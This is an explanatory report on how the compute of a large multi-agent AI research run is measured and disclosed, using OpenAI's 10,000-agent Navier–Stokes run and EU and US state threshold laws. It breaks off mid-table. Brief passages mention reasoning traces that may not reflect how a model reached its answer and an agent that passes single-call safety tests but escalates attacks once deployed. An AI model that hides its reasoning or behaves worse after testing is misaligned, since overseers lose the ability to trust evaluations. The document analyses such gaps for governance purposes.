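# Measuring and reporting the compute used by large multi-agent AI research runs

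## A research run by 10,000 agents and what its developer reported

AI developers now set large groups of agents to work on a single research problem for days at a time. An agent is one running instance of a model that can take actions, such as running code or sending messages, to complete a task. A run is all the work a coordinated group of agents does towards one goal, from the first launch to the result. Runs use a lot of computing power, or compute. One can measure it by the amount of text the models read and write, the number of arithmetic operations their chips perform, the hours the chips spend on them, or the cost.

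In September 2026 OpenAI announced that about 10,000 agents working at the same time had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems that the Clay Mathematics Institute named in 2000. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For roughly 90 years mathematicians had wanted to know whether, according to the equations, a three-dimensional fluid that starts out smoothly can develop a singularity, meaning that speeds in it grow without bound within a finite time. The agents proved that it can. In their solution, a smooth outside force acts on a fluid at rest, and a vortex forms that spirals inward and stretches as it speeds up.

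### How the run went

Most public information about the run comes from OpenAI's web post *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, published on September 8, 2026. The rest comes from what OpenAI staff told reporters. The company began training a new internal model on August 28. On September 1, while training continued, its researchers heard a rumor that somebody had resolved two Millennium problems. They decided to try the new model on all the open Millennium problems and a few other hard problems.

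The researchers split the agents into groups of various sizes, and agents could exchange messages only within their own group. They could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. OpenAI monitored and isolated them as it does in its other tests of frontier models. The official Navier–Stokes problem has four versions, A to D. In two of them, the statement to be proved is that solutions always stay smooth, and in the other two it is that solutions can break down. OpenAI gave the two pairs to separate groups.

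The first big result came from a problem about the Euler equations, which OpenAI had included as one of the "easier" ones. The Euler equations are the Navier–Stokes equations without viscosity, the fluid's internal friction. Nearly 100 agents worked together for about 50 hours and showed that an Euler flow can also develop a singularity, even with no outside force.

OpenAI then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and included the Euler result in their prompts. It did not report when it did this. The first agents started on September 1 and the Euler group needed about 50 hours, so the move cannot have come much before hour 50 of the 88-hour search. The concentrated work on Navier–Stokes therefore lasted at most about 38 hours.

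During the run, OpenAI switched the agents to a further trained version of the model when it became available. After the groups had spent some time on different approaches, the researchers also used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful insights from each group, and wrote new prompts that drew on them. In *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours*, the New York Times reporter Cade Metz quoted the OpenAI researcher Dan Roberts, who compared the staff to "a bumble bee cross-pollinating across different groups". The agents could not talk across groups themselves. The group that found the proof had received this kind of help from the staff.

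That group, with around 10,000 agents running at once, reached its result on Saturday, September 5, about 88 hours after OpenAI launched the first agents. GPT-6 Astra, a weaker model that OpenAI does offer to customers, then took another 17 hours to write the proof in Lean and verify it. Lean is a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a mathematical argument. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* explains that the remaining step for people is to confirm that the statement in Lean is equivalent to the one mathematicians set out to prove.

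### The published figures

OpenAI reported two sets of totals, one for Navier–Stokes and one for everything it attempted. It reported only the number of agents and the duration for the Euler result.

| | Navier–Stokes | Euler | All problems attempted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents at once | about 10,000 in the successful group | nearly 100 | not published |
| Time to the result | about 88 hours from the first launch, plus 17 for Lean | about 50 hours | not published |
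| Messages between agents | 2.7 million | not published | 4.9 million |
| Output tokens | about 130 billion | not published | about 300 billion |

A token is the unit of text that a model reads or writes, roughly three quarters of an English word. Output tokens are the ones it writes, so the agents produced something like 100 billion words on Navier–Stokes alone. Very little of that can have been conversation, because there were about 48,000 output tokens for every message, far more than a typical message would contain. Most of the text was presumably reasoning, drafts and code that the agents never sent to each other.

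OpenAI did not say whether the Navier–Stokes figure includes the groups that worked on versions A and B, which did not produce the answer. It also did not say whether the figure includes the Euler group, whose result OpenAI then gave to all the other groups, or the tokens that Codex and GPT-6 Astra used. What counts as part of the run matters a good deal, because OpenAI's figure for all problems is more than twice its figure for Navier–Stokes.

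OpenAI has given only an order of magnitude for the cost in dollars. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* reports that executives on a press call put the cost of solving the problem in the "millions of dollars". Sébastien Bubeck, an OpenAI researcher, gave Quanta Magazine an estimate of several million. Noam Brown, another OpenAI researcher, told reporters that it was a "very expensive process" and, in Metz's account, added that such costs tend to fall as the company becomes more efficient. None of these reports makes clear whether the figure refers to electricity, the rental value of the chips, or the list price an outside customer would pay for the same tokens.

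Outside estimates of the cost were higher. In *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the software developer Simon Willison calculated $15 million for all 300 billion output tokens at GPT-6 Astra's list price, but warned that nobody outside knew the internal model's cost structure. The headline of Latent Space's news digest *OpenAI reports Navier-Stokes singularity find in 88 hours* (2026) listed more than $40 million alongside the 130 billion tokens for Navier–Stokes, but that guess deserves little weight because it came with no derivation.

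### What OpenAI left out

OpenAI did not publish the number of input tokens, cached tokens or operations, the chip-hours, the model size, or the compute used by the agents' own programs. It also did not report when it changed the model or what share of the work each version did.

Input tokens are the ones a model reads, and in a run with many agents they can far outnumber the ones it writes. If one agent writes a 500-token message and 100 others read it, the readers take in a total of 50,000 input tokens. If a group of 10,000 reads it, the total is about 5 million. OpenAI did not say how many agents a typical message reached, so outsiders cannot calculate the amount of reading from the 2.7 million messages. An agent on a long task also rereads its own history at each new step. To avoid repeating computation, the system stores and reuses the processing of text the model has already read. Input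 tokens handled this way are called cached tokens. The chips skip most of the computation for them, so counting them as fresh input would exaggerate the work.

The arithmetic behind the tokens can be counted in FLOP. A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as multiplying two numbers, and laws and researchers usually state the size of an AI system's training in this unit. The research group Epoch AI uses it in *Estimation*, the notes to a database of notable AI models, and explains that it often has to estimate the number because papers and other sources do not report it straightforwardly.

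Training compute and inference compute are measured in the same unit. Training compute is the operations used to create or change a model's weights, the stored numbers that determine how it responds. Inference compute is the operations used to run a finished or partly trained model. The 10,000 agents used inference compute to produce their 130 billion output tokens. OpenAI was still training the same model at the time, and it published no figure for either kind of compute.

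An outsider could calculate the inference compute from the tokens only by also knowing the model's size, since a larger model generally performs more operations per token. Another method would be to use chip-hours, the number of chips multiplied by the hours each one was in use. Epoch AI used this kind of reasoning to estimate what OpenAI spent on compute in 2024. For one training run, it assumed a length of 90 to 165 days and a price of $1.50 to $3 per hour for an H100, a widely used Nvidia chip. Multiplied together, those two ranges alone span a factor of nearly four. For the Navier–Stokes run, an outsider would know the hours but not the number or type of chips. Memory and communication between chips also limit inference, and a November 2026 report listed on Epoch AI's *Our latest work* page compares AI hardware on both as well as on operations.

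Experiment compute is the operations in the programs that agents launch, including any training jobs, and a token count does not include it. An agent can write a simulation in a few hundred tokens and leave it running for a day. The amount of experiment compute in this run is hard even to guess. According to Quanta Magazine, most recent work on singularities in fluids followed a 2013 result by Thomas Hou and Guo Luo, who simulated a promising flow on computers and then proved that the errors in the simulation did not matter. The mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa developed a rival method that needs no computer. OpenAI's proof is pen-and-paper and, Quanta Magazine reports, draws heavily on their work, so the agents might have run few large simulations. But the 10,000 agents could run code and were instructed to explore a diversity of approaches, so they may well have tried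 the numerical route at length before dropping it.

Finally, OpenAI did not say when its agents switched from one checkpoint, a copy of the model's weights saved during training, to a later one. The later version did most of the work if the switch came at hour 20 but only the last part if it came at hour 80, although those final hours may still have mattered most. OpenAI gave August 28 as the date the model's training began, without saying whether it started from scratch or from an existing checkpoint. Ethan Knight of OpenAI wrote, in a post that Latent Space collected, that the company had spent the past year training models to collaborate by reinforcement learning, a method in which a model improves through trial and error. Some of the training compute behind the result may therefore predate the model by a year.

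### Who would want a compute figure

When OpenAI's researchers moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes, they were rationing compute, so they needed some idea of how much each problem was using and what it was likely to return. The company already tracks its staff's token use. According to IT Masters Mag's *OpenAI gasta $7,000 dólares al día por investigador en tokens*, the median OpenAI researcher was using more than $600 of tokens a day at list prices in mid-August 2026, and some used more than $7,000. OpenAI published those numbers as evidence that agents were changing how its researchers work, but it cautioned, in a passage quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI says some researchers are blowing through $7,000 in AI tokens*, that overall progress would probably not keep pace with them. If OpenAI can price one researcher's tokens by the day, it can presumably do the same for an 88-hour run.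 Most of the missing figures therefore probably exist, and OpenAI either chose not to publish them or did not think anyone would ask.

A regulator has different reasons to ask about compute. It cannot easily measure how capable or dangerous a model is, but it can ask how much compute went into it, and current laws place duties on developers according to training compute. It may also want to know how much work a company can direct at a single goal before anyone outside hears of it. Here the public learned about the model and its result on the same day, September 8, eleven days after the date OpenAI reported for the start of training. If the goal had been a weapon or a way to break into other people's computers, the number of agents and the compute they used would have mattered at least as much as the size of the training run.

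OpenAI released the paper and the Lean files. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* points out that anyone can therefore have a machine verify the argument without taking the company's word for it. No such check exists for the 130 billion tokens or the "millions of dollars". Readers also can't learn much from a correct proof about how the agents found it. Mathematicians interviewed for NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) accepted the result but found the 166-page proof very hard to learn from, and Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University said that the paper "is not written for humans".

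AI researchers will want to know what made the difference: a better model, more agents, the Euler result in the prompt, or the ideas that staff carried between groups. Knight thought that large amounts of parallel inference compute, with the agents left to organize themselves, are among the most effective ways to solve hard problems. That may be right, but one success with an unknown amount of compute is weak evidence for it. A better test would include how far a single agent, or 100, would have got with the same budget. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reported that on November 20 the mathematicians Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, a rival developer, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. Judging which team got more out of its compute would require a figure from each, counted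 in the same way.

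## The case for counting only training compute, as current law does

The AI laws of the European Union and three US states each set a threshold for training compute, above which a developer must assess a model's risks and report on them. None of the four sets a threshold for inference compute. Some people think lawmakers were right to count only training compute. On that view, a run like OpenAI's needs no compute figure of its own.

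### What the four laws require

The EU's AI Act has the lowest threshold. It has a class for general-purpose models "with systemic risk", whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A model is presumed to belong to this class if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission's official online copy of the provision, *Article 51*, still had that number as of July 27, 2026. The duties fall on the provider, the company that develops a model and puts it on the EU market.

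In the three states the threshold is 10^26 operations, ten times higher. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), or SB 53, counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification toward the total. A company that trains a model above the threshold, or starts to, is a "frontier developer". If it also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before, it is a "large frontier developer" and has more duties.

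New York adopted the same threshold and counting rule in the State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which rewrote the state's RAISE Act. Illinois did the same in SB 315, the General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which the governor signed on July 6, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The three laws are so alike that the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine calls them a de facto national standard in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

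| Law | Threshold | Who reports to whom | What and when | In force in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Provider to the European Commission | Notice with an estimate of training compute, within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that the model will pass it | Yes, since August 2025, with fines since August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 operations | Frontier developers to the public; large ones also to the Office of Emergency Services | Transparency report by the time of release. Large developers: a public risk framework, and summaries of risk assessments of internal use, normally every three months | Yes, since January 2026 |
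| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 operations | As in California, but to an office in the Department of Financial Services | As in California, plus a statement of ownership and contacts every two years | No, starts January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 operations | As in California, but to the state's emergency management agency | As in California, plus a yearly statement of ownership and contacts; risk framework and independent audits only from 2028 | No, starts January 1, 2027 |

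All four laws also require companies to report certain incidents, on separate deadlines. Earlier, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 directed agencies to require reports on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but President Trump revoked it when he took office.

Only the EU requires companies to report how much compute they used. The state laws use that number only to determine who has duties. A Californian transparency report must include the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions, along with the developer's website and a way to contact it. Large developers must also include summaries of their risk assessments. Neither list includes compute, so a company has to know roughly how much it used but need not publish the figure.

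### How the European Commission adds up training compute

A compute threshold is clear only if it is clear which compute counts toward it. Most published estimates cover just the final pre-training run, the long first phase in which a model learns from a huge body of data. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), however, a provider should generally count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, including pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data, which is training material that another model wrote. The guidelines don't bind companies, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

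If the synthetic data is private, the provider has to count the compute behind everything it generated, even the parts it threw away. In the guidelines' example, a company that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 must count all 100, because it needed all of them to find the 10. If a company builds a model by merging the weights of older ones, it also counts the compute used to produce those weights.

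The list of things a provider may leave out is longer. It includes:

- synthetic data that anyone can access
- tests that only diagnose the model, such as evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave)
- research that helps only through what people learn from it, including failed experiments
- the training of a parent model whose abilities the developer then distills into a smaller one
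- the training of helper models, such as those that score answers during reinforcement learning

Some of these exclusions let developers leave out a lot of compute. A developer could use 10^26 FLOP on a parent model and count none of it toward the total for a smaller model distilled from the parent, even though the smaller model might be nearly as capable. The parent would have its own total, but the rules for models on the market might not apply to it if the developer never sold it.

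Providers can estimate the total in either of two ways. The hardware method multiplies four numbers:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L is the time in seconds, H is each chip's peak operations per second, and U is the share of that peak the chip reaches. In one of the guidelines' worked examples, a developer used H100 chips for a total of 370,000 hours. If each chip ran at half its peak of 989 trillion operations per second, the total is about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

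The other method starts from the model's design. For many large language models, the approximation is:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Training a model takes about 6 × P × D FLOP, where P is the number of parameters, mostly weights, and D is the number of training tokens. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token, about two to process the token and about four more to work out how to adjust the weights. A model with 1.54 billion parameters and 18 trillion training tokens therefore took about 1.7 × 10^23 FLOP to train.

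A provider reports its estimate to two significant figures, and the estimate may be off by up to 30% of the reported figure. If a provider reports 2.3 × 10^25, the true value could be between 1.6 and 3.0 × 10^25. That is imprecise for accounting but good enough to sort models whose compute differs by factors of ten.

### Whether the EU asks for an inference figure

The notice to the Commission is about training. Providers of general-purpose models must also keep technical documentation and show it to the EU's AI Office on request. Annex XI of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act requires this documentation to include the compute used to train the model, the training time, and the model's known or estimated energy consumption. These items do not mention inference by name.

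The energy item on the list comes closest, since its wording is not limited to training and could be read as covering the electricity a model uses when it runs. Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, says in *Energy and resource efficiency* that a provider that doesn't know the energy consumption can base it on the compute used. But White & Case points out in *Energy efficiency requirements under the EU AI Act* that the duty falls only on the provider, so a customer that runs thousands of agents on someone else's model has nothing to document under this item. More detailed rules do not seem close. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) describes an internal Commission note that put energy reporting among the matters to set aside this year.

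Even if a provider documented the energy or compute of a typical query, perhaps under the EU's voluntary Code of Practice, the AI Office would not learn from that description of the model that somebody had used it for 88 hours with 10,000 agents.

### Why training compute is a good thing to count

The best argument for these laws is that they can alert regulators to a powerful model before anyone uses it. People learn much of what a model can do only afterwards. Recital 111 of the AI Act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, acknowledges this problem and uses training compute as a stand-in. Companies have to reserve chips months ahead, so they can estimate the total before a model exists. Nobody could have made such an estimate for the Navier–Stokes run, because OpenAI did not know at launch which problem would prove tractable or how many agents it would move to that problem.

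A company uses training compute once, whereas inference compute keeps growing for as long as people use the model. A law article, *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, notes that the total inference compute of a widely used system can exceed its training compute by several orders of magnitude. A threshold on that total would mostly capture popular products. For example, a homework helper with 100 million users would cross it long before a model that a few people used to design pathogens.

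Training compute is also linked to capability. As developers add compute, along with data and parameters, a model's prediction errors fall quite smoothly, though its practical abilities improve less evenly. Early versions of GPT-3, a 2020 OpenAI language model, could hardly do arithmetic until performance jumped at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Compute therefore gives a rough ranking of models and some warning that a bigger one may have unexpected capabilities. According to the same article, however, much cheaper improvements after pre-training can be worth a fivefold increase in training compute, and some more than a twentyfold one. The article also describes MegaSyn, a drug-discovery tool that found tens of thousands of candidate poisons in under six hours when researchers repurposed it to look for them. Specialized models like MegaSyn can take far less compute to train than a large language model,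 so a measure based only on training compute will miss them.

The thresholds also exempt most people from counting compute. This includes someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe and a university group that trains a modest model, since reaching 10^25 FLOP costs many millions of dollars. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider itself only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model at the EU threshold, that would be over 3 × 10^24 FLOP, far more than ordinary fine-tuning uses.

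Defenders can support the threshold without believing that models become dangerous at exactly 10^25. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* recommends using a threshold as a filter that triggers a closer look. The EU law roughly takes this approach. A provider whose model exceeds the threshold can submit benchmark results to argue that the model is less capable than its training compute would lead regulators to expect, but the provider bears the burden of proof. The European Commission itself calls training compute an imperfect proxy for capability.

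From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must annually review the definitions that set its compute threshold. It must consider whether a company can tell before training if the law will apply, how simple that is to determine, and whether outsiders can verify it. Training compute does well on the first two criteria but less well on the third, since outsiders don't know how much compute was used to train the model behind the Navier–Stokes proof. They would have the same difficulty verifying inference compute, and companies would also have to keep records of every run.

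### The Navier–Stokes run under these rules

OpenAI is large enough to fall under the heavier duties in California. It has not said whether it had trained the new model from scratch since August 28, four days before the launch, or built on an existing model. The answer determines whether the law covered the model when the agents started. By the Commission's hardware formula, reaching the threshold of 10^26 operations from scratch in four days would take about 585,000 H100 chips at half of peak performance. It would take fewer newer chips, but the cluster would still be huge. If OpenAI built on an existing model, the compute used to train that model counts too, and the total may have been above the threshold on the first day.

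Even if SB 53 did cover the model, OpenAI would not have had to publish a transparency report, because the law defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, and only OpenAI's own staff were using it. The law also requires a large developer's framework to describe how the developer reviews risk assessments before using a model "extensively internally". It doesn't define that phrase, but running 10,000 agents at once would seem to qualify. If OpenAI assessed the catastrophic risk of such use, it had to send a summary to the Office of Emergency Services on the regular schedule. That summary is confidential and need not include the number of agents, the number of tokens or any other measure of compute.

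The New York and Illinois laws had not taken effect in September, but the outcome would have been much the same if they had.

How the EU rules apply depends on what OpenAI planned to do with the model. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research or development before they are put on the market. But a company that intends to sell a model in the EU should estimate its training compute before the main training run and notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that it will exceed 10^25 FLOP. If OpenAI started a new model for the European market on August 28, the notice was due by September 11 at the latest. If it started a further stage of an older model that day, the guidelines treat both stages as one model, and an earlier notice would probably have been enough.

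No such notice would have included the run. The agents used inference compute to solve problems, and none of that work appears to have made the model better. OpenAI also described the run as a way to evaluate its model on hard problems, and evaluation is on the Commission's list of exclusions. That would change if OpenAI later trained a model on what the agents wrote, because the rule on private synthetic data would then apply.

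Even then the addition might be small. Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, a third of the six in the training formula. The model's size is unknown, but if it used a trillion parameters for each token, writing 130 billion tokens took roughly 2.6 × 10^23 FLOP. That is under 3% of the EU threshold and about 0.3% of the American one. The agents' reading and long contexts would add to this, perhaps a lot. Still, a defender of the current laws can fairly reply that a famous run may use far less compute than training the model behind it.

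### Small models that run for a long time

The main objection to counting only training compute is that a developer can keep a model below the threshold and make up for it by letting the model work longer on each problem. Caparelli Piochi gives the example of DeepSeek-R1 in *The Inference Gap*. This Chinese model, which writes out long chains of reasoning before it answers, took about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP to train, roughly a third of the EU threshold, yet it matched the reported performance of OpenAI's o1. The example shows that a model below the threshold could reach the frontier at the time. It is less clear how much of the model's performance came from longer reasoning and how much from better training.

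Defenders of counting only training compute could argue for a lower threshold, which the Commission can set without a new law. A threshold of 3 × 10^24 FLOP would have covered DeepSeek-R1. But the current threshold already seems too low to many people. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would pass 10^25 FLOP within months and that experts and EU governments wanted an update. The Commission had not committed to one, although the internal note that LexisNexis describes listed a review of the threshold among this year's priorities. According to research cited in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, better algorithms have the same effect as doubling training compute about every nine months. At that rate, a capability that once took 10^25 FLOP takes 10^24 after two and a half years. Regulators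 would have to keep lowering the threshold to catch the same capability, and each time they would cover more models that are nowhere near the frontier.

A better reply is to add capability tests. EU law already allows for this, because a model can be placed in the systemic-risk class for its capabilities alone, whatever its training compute. The Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative. The criteria in Annex XIII of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act include the number of parameters, the size and quality of the training data, and the kinds of input and output. The three states' laws have no such provision, so they don't cover a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations, however capable it is. But tests bring back the problem of inference, because someone has to decide how long the model may work on each test and how many copies may work together. A model that fails alone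 in ten minutes might succeed as a group of 100 copies in two days.

The last reply is to regulate the company instead of the model. New York has moved a little in this direction. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the state replaced a compute-based definition of a large developer with California's $500 million revenue test. But the revenue test applies only to companies that have crossed the compute threshold. To meet the objection, a law would have to drop that threshold or set it much lower for rich companies. A revenue test could also miss a young laboratory that raises billions from investors and sells almost nothing.

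The objection matters less for the Navier–Stokes run than it first seems. It would be surprising if a model stronger than GPT-6 Astra stayed below 10^26 operations for long, so the filter probably works in this case. Current laws don't require the company to report how it then uses the model, but New York may be able to add that requirement without a new statute. From January 2027, the office in charge of the RAISE Act can consider additional reporting requirements if it decides that they would help safety and transparency.

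## The case for declaring the compute that agents use at run time

A model's performance depends on the compute it uses at run time as well as on its weights. A model that can write a million tokens of reasoning may solve problems that it fails when it has to answer at once, and a group of agents running the same model for several days may solve even more. Some researchers therefore want to count inference compute too. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025), for example, calls it prudent to include inference in any measure of performance. For a run like OpenAI's, this would mean declaring the run's compute budget, much as EU law already requires the company to estimate the compute used to train a model.

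### Ord's argument

The best-known version of the argument is Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, an essay that Oxford University researcher Toby Ord wrote in February 2025. It starts from a change in how developers improved their models. From 2020 to 2024, they increased pre-training compute about fivefold each year. Then employees of leading companies told reporters that going far beyond the size of GPT-4 had brought only modest gains, possibly because good training text was running out. Around the same time, OpenAI announced o1, whose score on a hard mathematics test rose as it used more inference compute on each problem.

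Ord next puts a rough exchange rate on the two kinds of compute. Earlier research suggested that ten times more inference compute on a task often helps as much as three to ten times more pre-training compute. Ord's rule of thumb is:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

Suppose a developer trains a model with 10^24 FLOP and then gives it 10,000 times the usual inference compute, an increase of four orders of magnitude. That is equivalent to 0.7 × 4 = 2.8 orders of magnitude more training compute, so the model should perform roughly like one trained with 10^27 FLOP. The EU and American thresholds both lie between 10^24 and 10^27 FLOP, so the model would fall below both despite its performance.

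Companies could afford that multiplier for a few important tasks, but not for every user. Ord thinks the main limit is that many methods plateau, so more compute eventually stops helping. But developers were quickly increasing the amount of compute that models could use before reaching that point. OpenAI's o3 made use of 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini, the company's smallest reasoning model.

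Besides using inference in deployment, when a finished model works on somebody's task, a company can use it inside the laboratory to build its next model. The company lets a model think for a long time, trains a new model to give the same answers without the long thinking, and repeats the cycle with the new model. Google DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero improved this way. Within 72 hours it was winning by 100 games to none against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. Nobody knew whether the method would work as well for language models. If it did, Ord warned, a company's best model could improve a great deal without anyone outside knowing, because the EU's oversight begins only when the company puts the model on the market.

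### Which kind of inference a large research run is

The Navier–Stokes run has features of both. It was technically like deployment, because the agents used inference compute on their task and nothing OpenAI has published suggests that their work changed the model's weights. But the run had no customer, the model was unreleased and still in training, and the public heard of the run only after it had ended. Ord worries about this kind of secrecy in the laboratory. The run's output could also be used for training later, since Ord's main example of good synthetic data is proofs and programs that a company generates in bulk and then checks.

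The developer itself used inference techniques in this run, on its own chips. In a report on the EU threshold, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre left such techniques out because others would adopt them "downstream" of the developer, so its reason for ignoring inference does not fit a run like this one.

Ord revised the essay in October 2025 for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a nonprofit in London. The resulting report, *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025), is more cautious. In February Ord described inference scaling as "breaking" the strategy of compute thresholds, but by October he described it only as complicating that strategy. He also changed the level at which training might stall from GPT-4 to GPT-5. He argues that regulators need not abandon thresholds, because the most capable models will probably still be ones with a lot of training compute,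 and those models benefit from extra inference too. He also notes that the EU's Code of Practice already requires developers to take inference compute into account. Because Ord wrote both, the report is not independent support for the essay.

Ord wants companies to disclose the current capabilities of their systems and their plans to improve them, but does not propose that they declare the budget of a run. Ord also argues against adding inference to the legal threshold, because a threshold is meant to pick out dangerous objects, and whether a model crossed the new one would depend on how somebody used it. A declaration can avoid this problem because the company only has to tell a regulator that a large run is happening, and nobody has to sort models into dangerous and safe ones.

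### Budgets, tests and reasoning traces

Caparelli Piochi's *The Inference Gap*, presented in 2026 at the machine learning conference ICML, comes closer to proposing a declaration. It describes three gaps in current governance and proposes a reform for each.

| Gap | What goes wrong | Proposed reform | How to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold decoupling | A model below the training threshold reaches frontier performance through extra inference | Declare the largest reasoning budget that a user can set for one call to the model | Signed technical specifications and logs fit for an audit |
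| Evaluation staleness | Safety tests at one fixed budget say little about the model at a larger budget | Repeat dangerous-capability tests, up to the largest budget in deployment | Benchmarks calibrated to that budget |
| Reasoning opacity | Auditors cannot see hidden reasoning, and visible reasoning may not reflect how the model reached its answer | Log full reasoning traces in high-risk uses and show them to auditors on request | Developers disclose reasoning that is not in words, and training methods that make traces less faithful |

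The EU could add all three to its Code of Practice as technical annexes, and none requires a research breakthrough. When a model's weights are downloadable, no provider controls the computers it runs on, so the budget would go in the model's public documentation instead.

The budget in this proposal applies to a single call. That is too narrow for a run, which can have thousands of agents, each making hundreds of calls. If the 10,000 agents in the successful group wrote all of the 130 billion tokens, each wrote 13 million on average. A regulator who knew only the limit per call could not have predicted that average or the total.

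Caparelli Piochi recognizes that agents make each gap worse. The paper's example is a cybersecurity agent that passes its safety test in a single call but, once deployed, tries one attack after another and looks up newly disclosed software flaws. Caparelli Piochi also warns that agents can use far more compute at inference than was used to train their model. That may be true over a model's lifetime, but the Navier–Stokes run probably used far less compute than its model's training.

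Testing at the largest budget also becomes awkward at this scale, because a company would have to run 10,000 agents for 88 hours to find out beforehand what they can do in that time. It could instead test at several smaller budgets and extrapolate. In *Position*, Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) consider this approach more promising for inference than for most other sources of improvement.

### Gains that come from outside the model

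Goemans and colleagues work at Google DeepMind and GovAI. Their paper introduces the term "non-model gains" for improvements in capability that do not come from a better base model, and distinguishes three kinds that matter now:

- Inference gain comes from more compute at run time. DeepSeek-V3.2 beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens.
- Systems gain comes from what developers build around a model, such as tools, elaborate prompts and groups of agents. Google DeepMind's Big Sleep combined a language model with a code browser and a debugger, and became the first such agent to discover a previously unknown software vulnerability.
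- Asset gain comes from things the developer and its testers don't have, such as classified data or a government's expertise in nuclear physics.

According to the paper, three more will probably matter later: putting models in robots, letting them keep learning after release, and the combined effects of very wide use.

OpenAI's run had at least the first two, since its agents also worked in groups and had tools. A token count covers only the inference gain, which is one reason for a declaration to include the number of agents. Patricia Paskov of the research organization RAND gave another in a talk summarized in *Technical Innovations for AI Policy 2026*. Paskov argued that existing frameworks all assume a single model, although agents that are safe individually can still do harm when they interact.

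According to Goemans and colleagues, developers are starting to ask what someone with given resources could get out of a model in a given time, rather than what the model is capable of. A regulator could hardly answer that new question for a company's own runs without knowing the resources and the time. The paper also gives the opposing view, that the base model still limits what everything else can achieve. Big Sleep and most other impressive systems used models at or near the frontier, as did OpenAI's run. Goemans and colleagues want to add to the existing regulation of models, not replace it.

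### How much inference can replace training

Fernando Ruiloba Portilla tested Ord's argument against data during a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence. MIRI's proposed agreement would set much lower thresholds than current law. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, require approval and oversight above 10^22, and ban post-training above 10^23. A ban like this would fail if extra inference could easily make up for reduced training.

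Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, combined public benchmark results with estimates of each model's training compute, sorted the results by the number of tokens the models had used, and averaged the ten best scores at each level. In every period studied, scores rose with more tokens and then flattened. Models with more training compute scored higher at every token budget. A model trained with a tenth of the compute needed about 25 times as much inference (1.4 orders of magnitude) to reach the same score. The ratio was slightly lower in the paper's worked example, which used a score of 70% on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions. Models trained with about 10^25 FLOP needed 111,300 tokens to reach that score, and those trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million, or 14 times as many.

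Ruiloba Portilla concludes that these results weaken Ord's first argument, about deployment. Yet the exchange rate is almost exactly Ord's, since 1 divided by 1.4 is about 0.7. The two differ on how far inference can be scaled at that rate. Getting from 10^24 to 10^27 would take an inference multiplier of about 16,000, and the curves flatten before that point. On most of the benchmarks, however, newer models could use more tokens before their scores stopped rising.

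Models with more training compute may do better partly because they are newer and better designed. A comparison of two OpenAI models released on the same day avoids this problem. The larger one, with nine times the training compute, scored higher throughout. It also gained about five times as much from each extra token on a scientific coding test, though the smaller model gained more on another test.

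MIRI's thresholds remain useful against extra inference in deployment. Ord's second worry, about inference that helps to build the next model, is harder to dismiss because such inference is quickly getting cheaper. But there is little data, most of the training figures are estimates, and the analysis leaves out repeated sampling, in which a model makes many attempts and keeps the best. A run with 10,000 agents is more like repeated sampling than like one model thinking for longer, so the plateaus are weak evidence of where such a run would stop improving.

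### What a declaration for one run would contain

None of these works provides a reporting form for a whole run, but together they suggest what one should include. The table fills in such a form for the Navier–Stokes run, as far as OpenAI's published account allows.

| Item | Why a regulator would want it | What OpenAI has published |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | To tell mathematics from, say, a search for software vulnerabilities | Evaluating a new model on the open Millennium problems and a few others, later mainly on Navier–Stokes |
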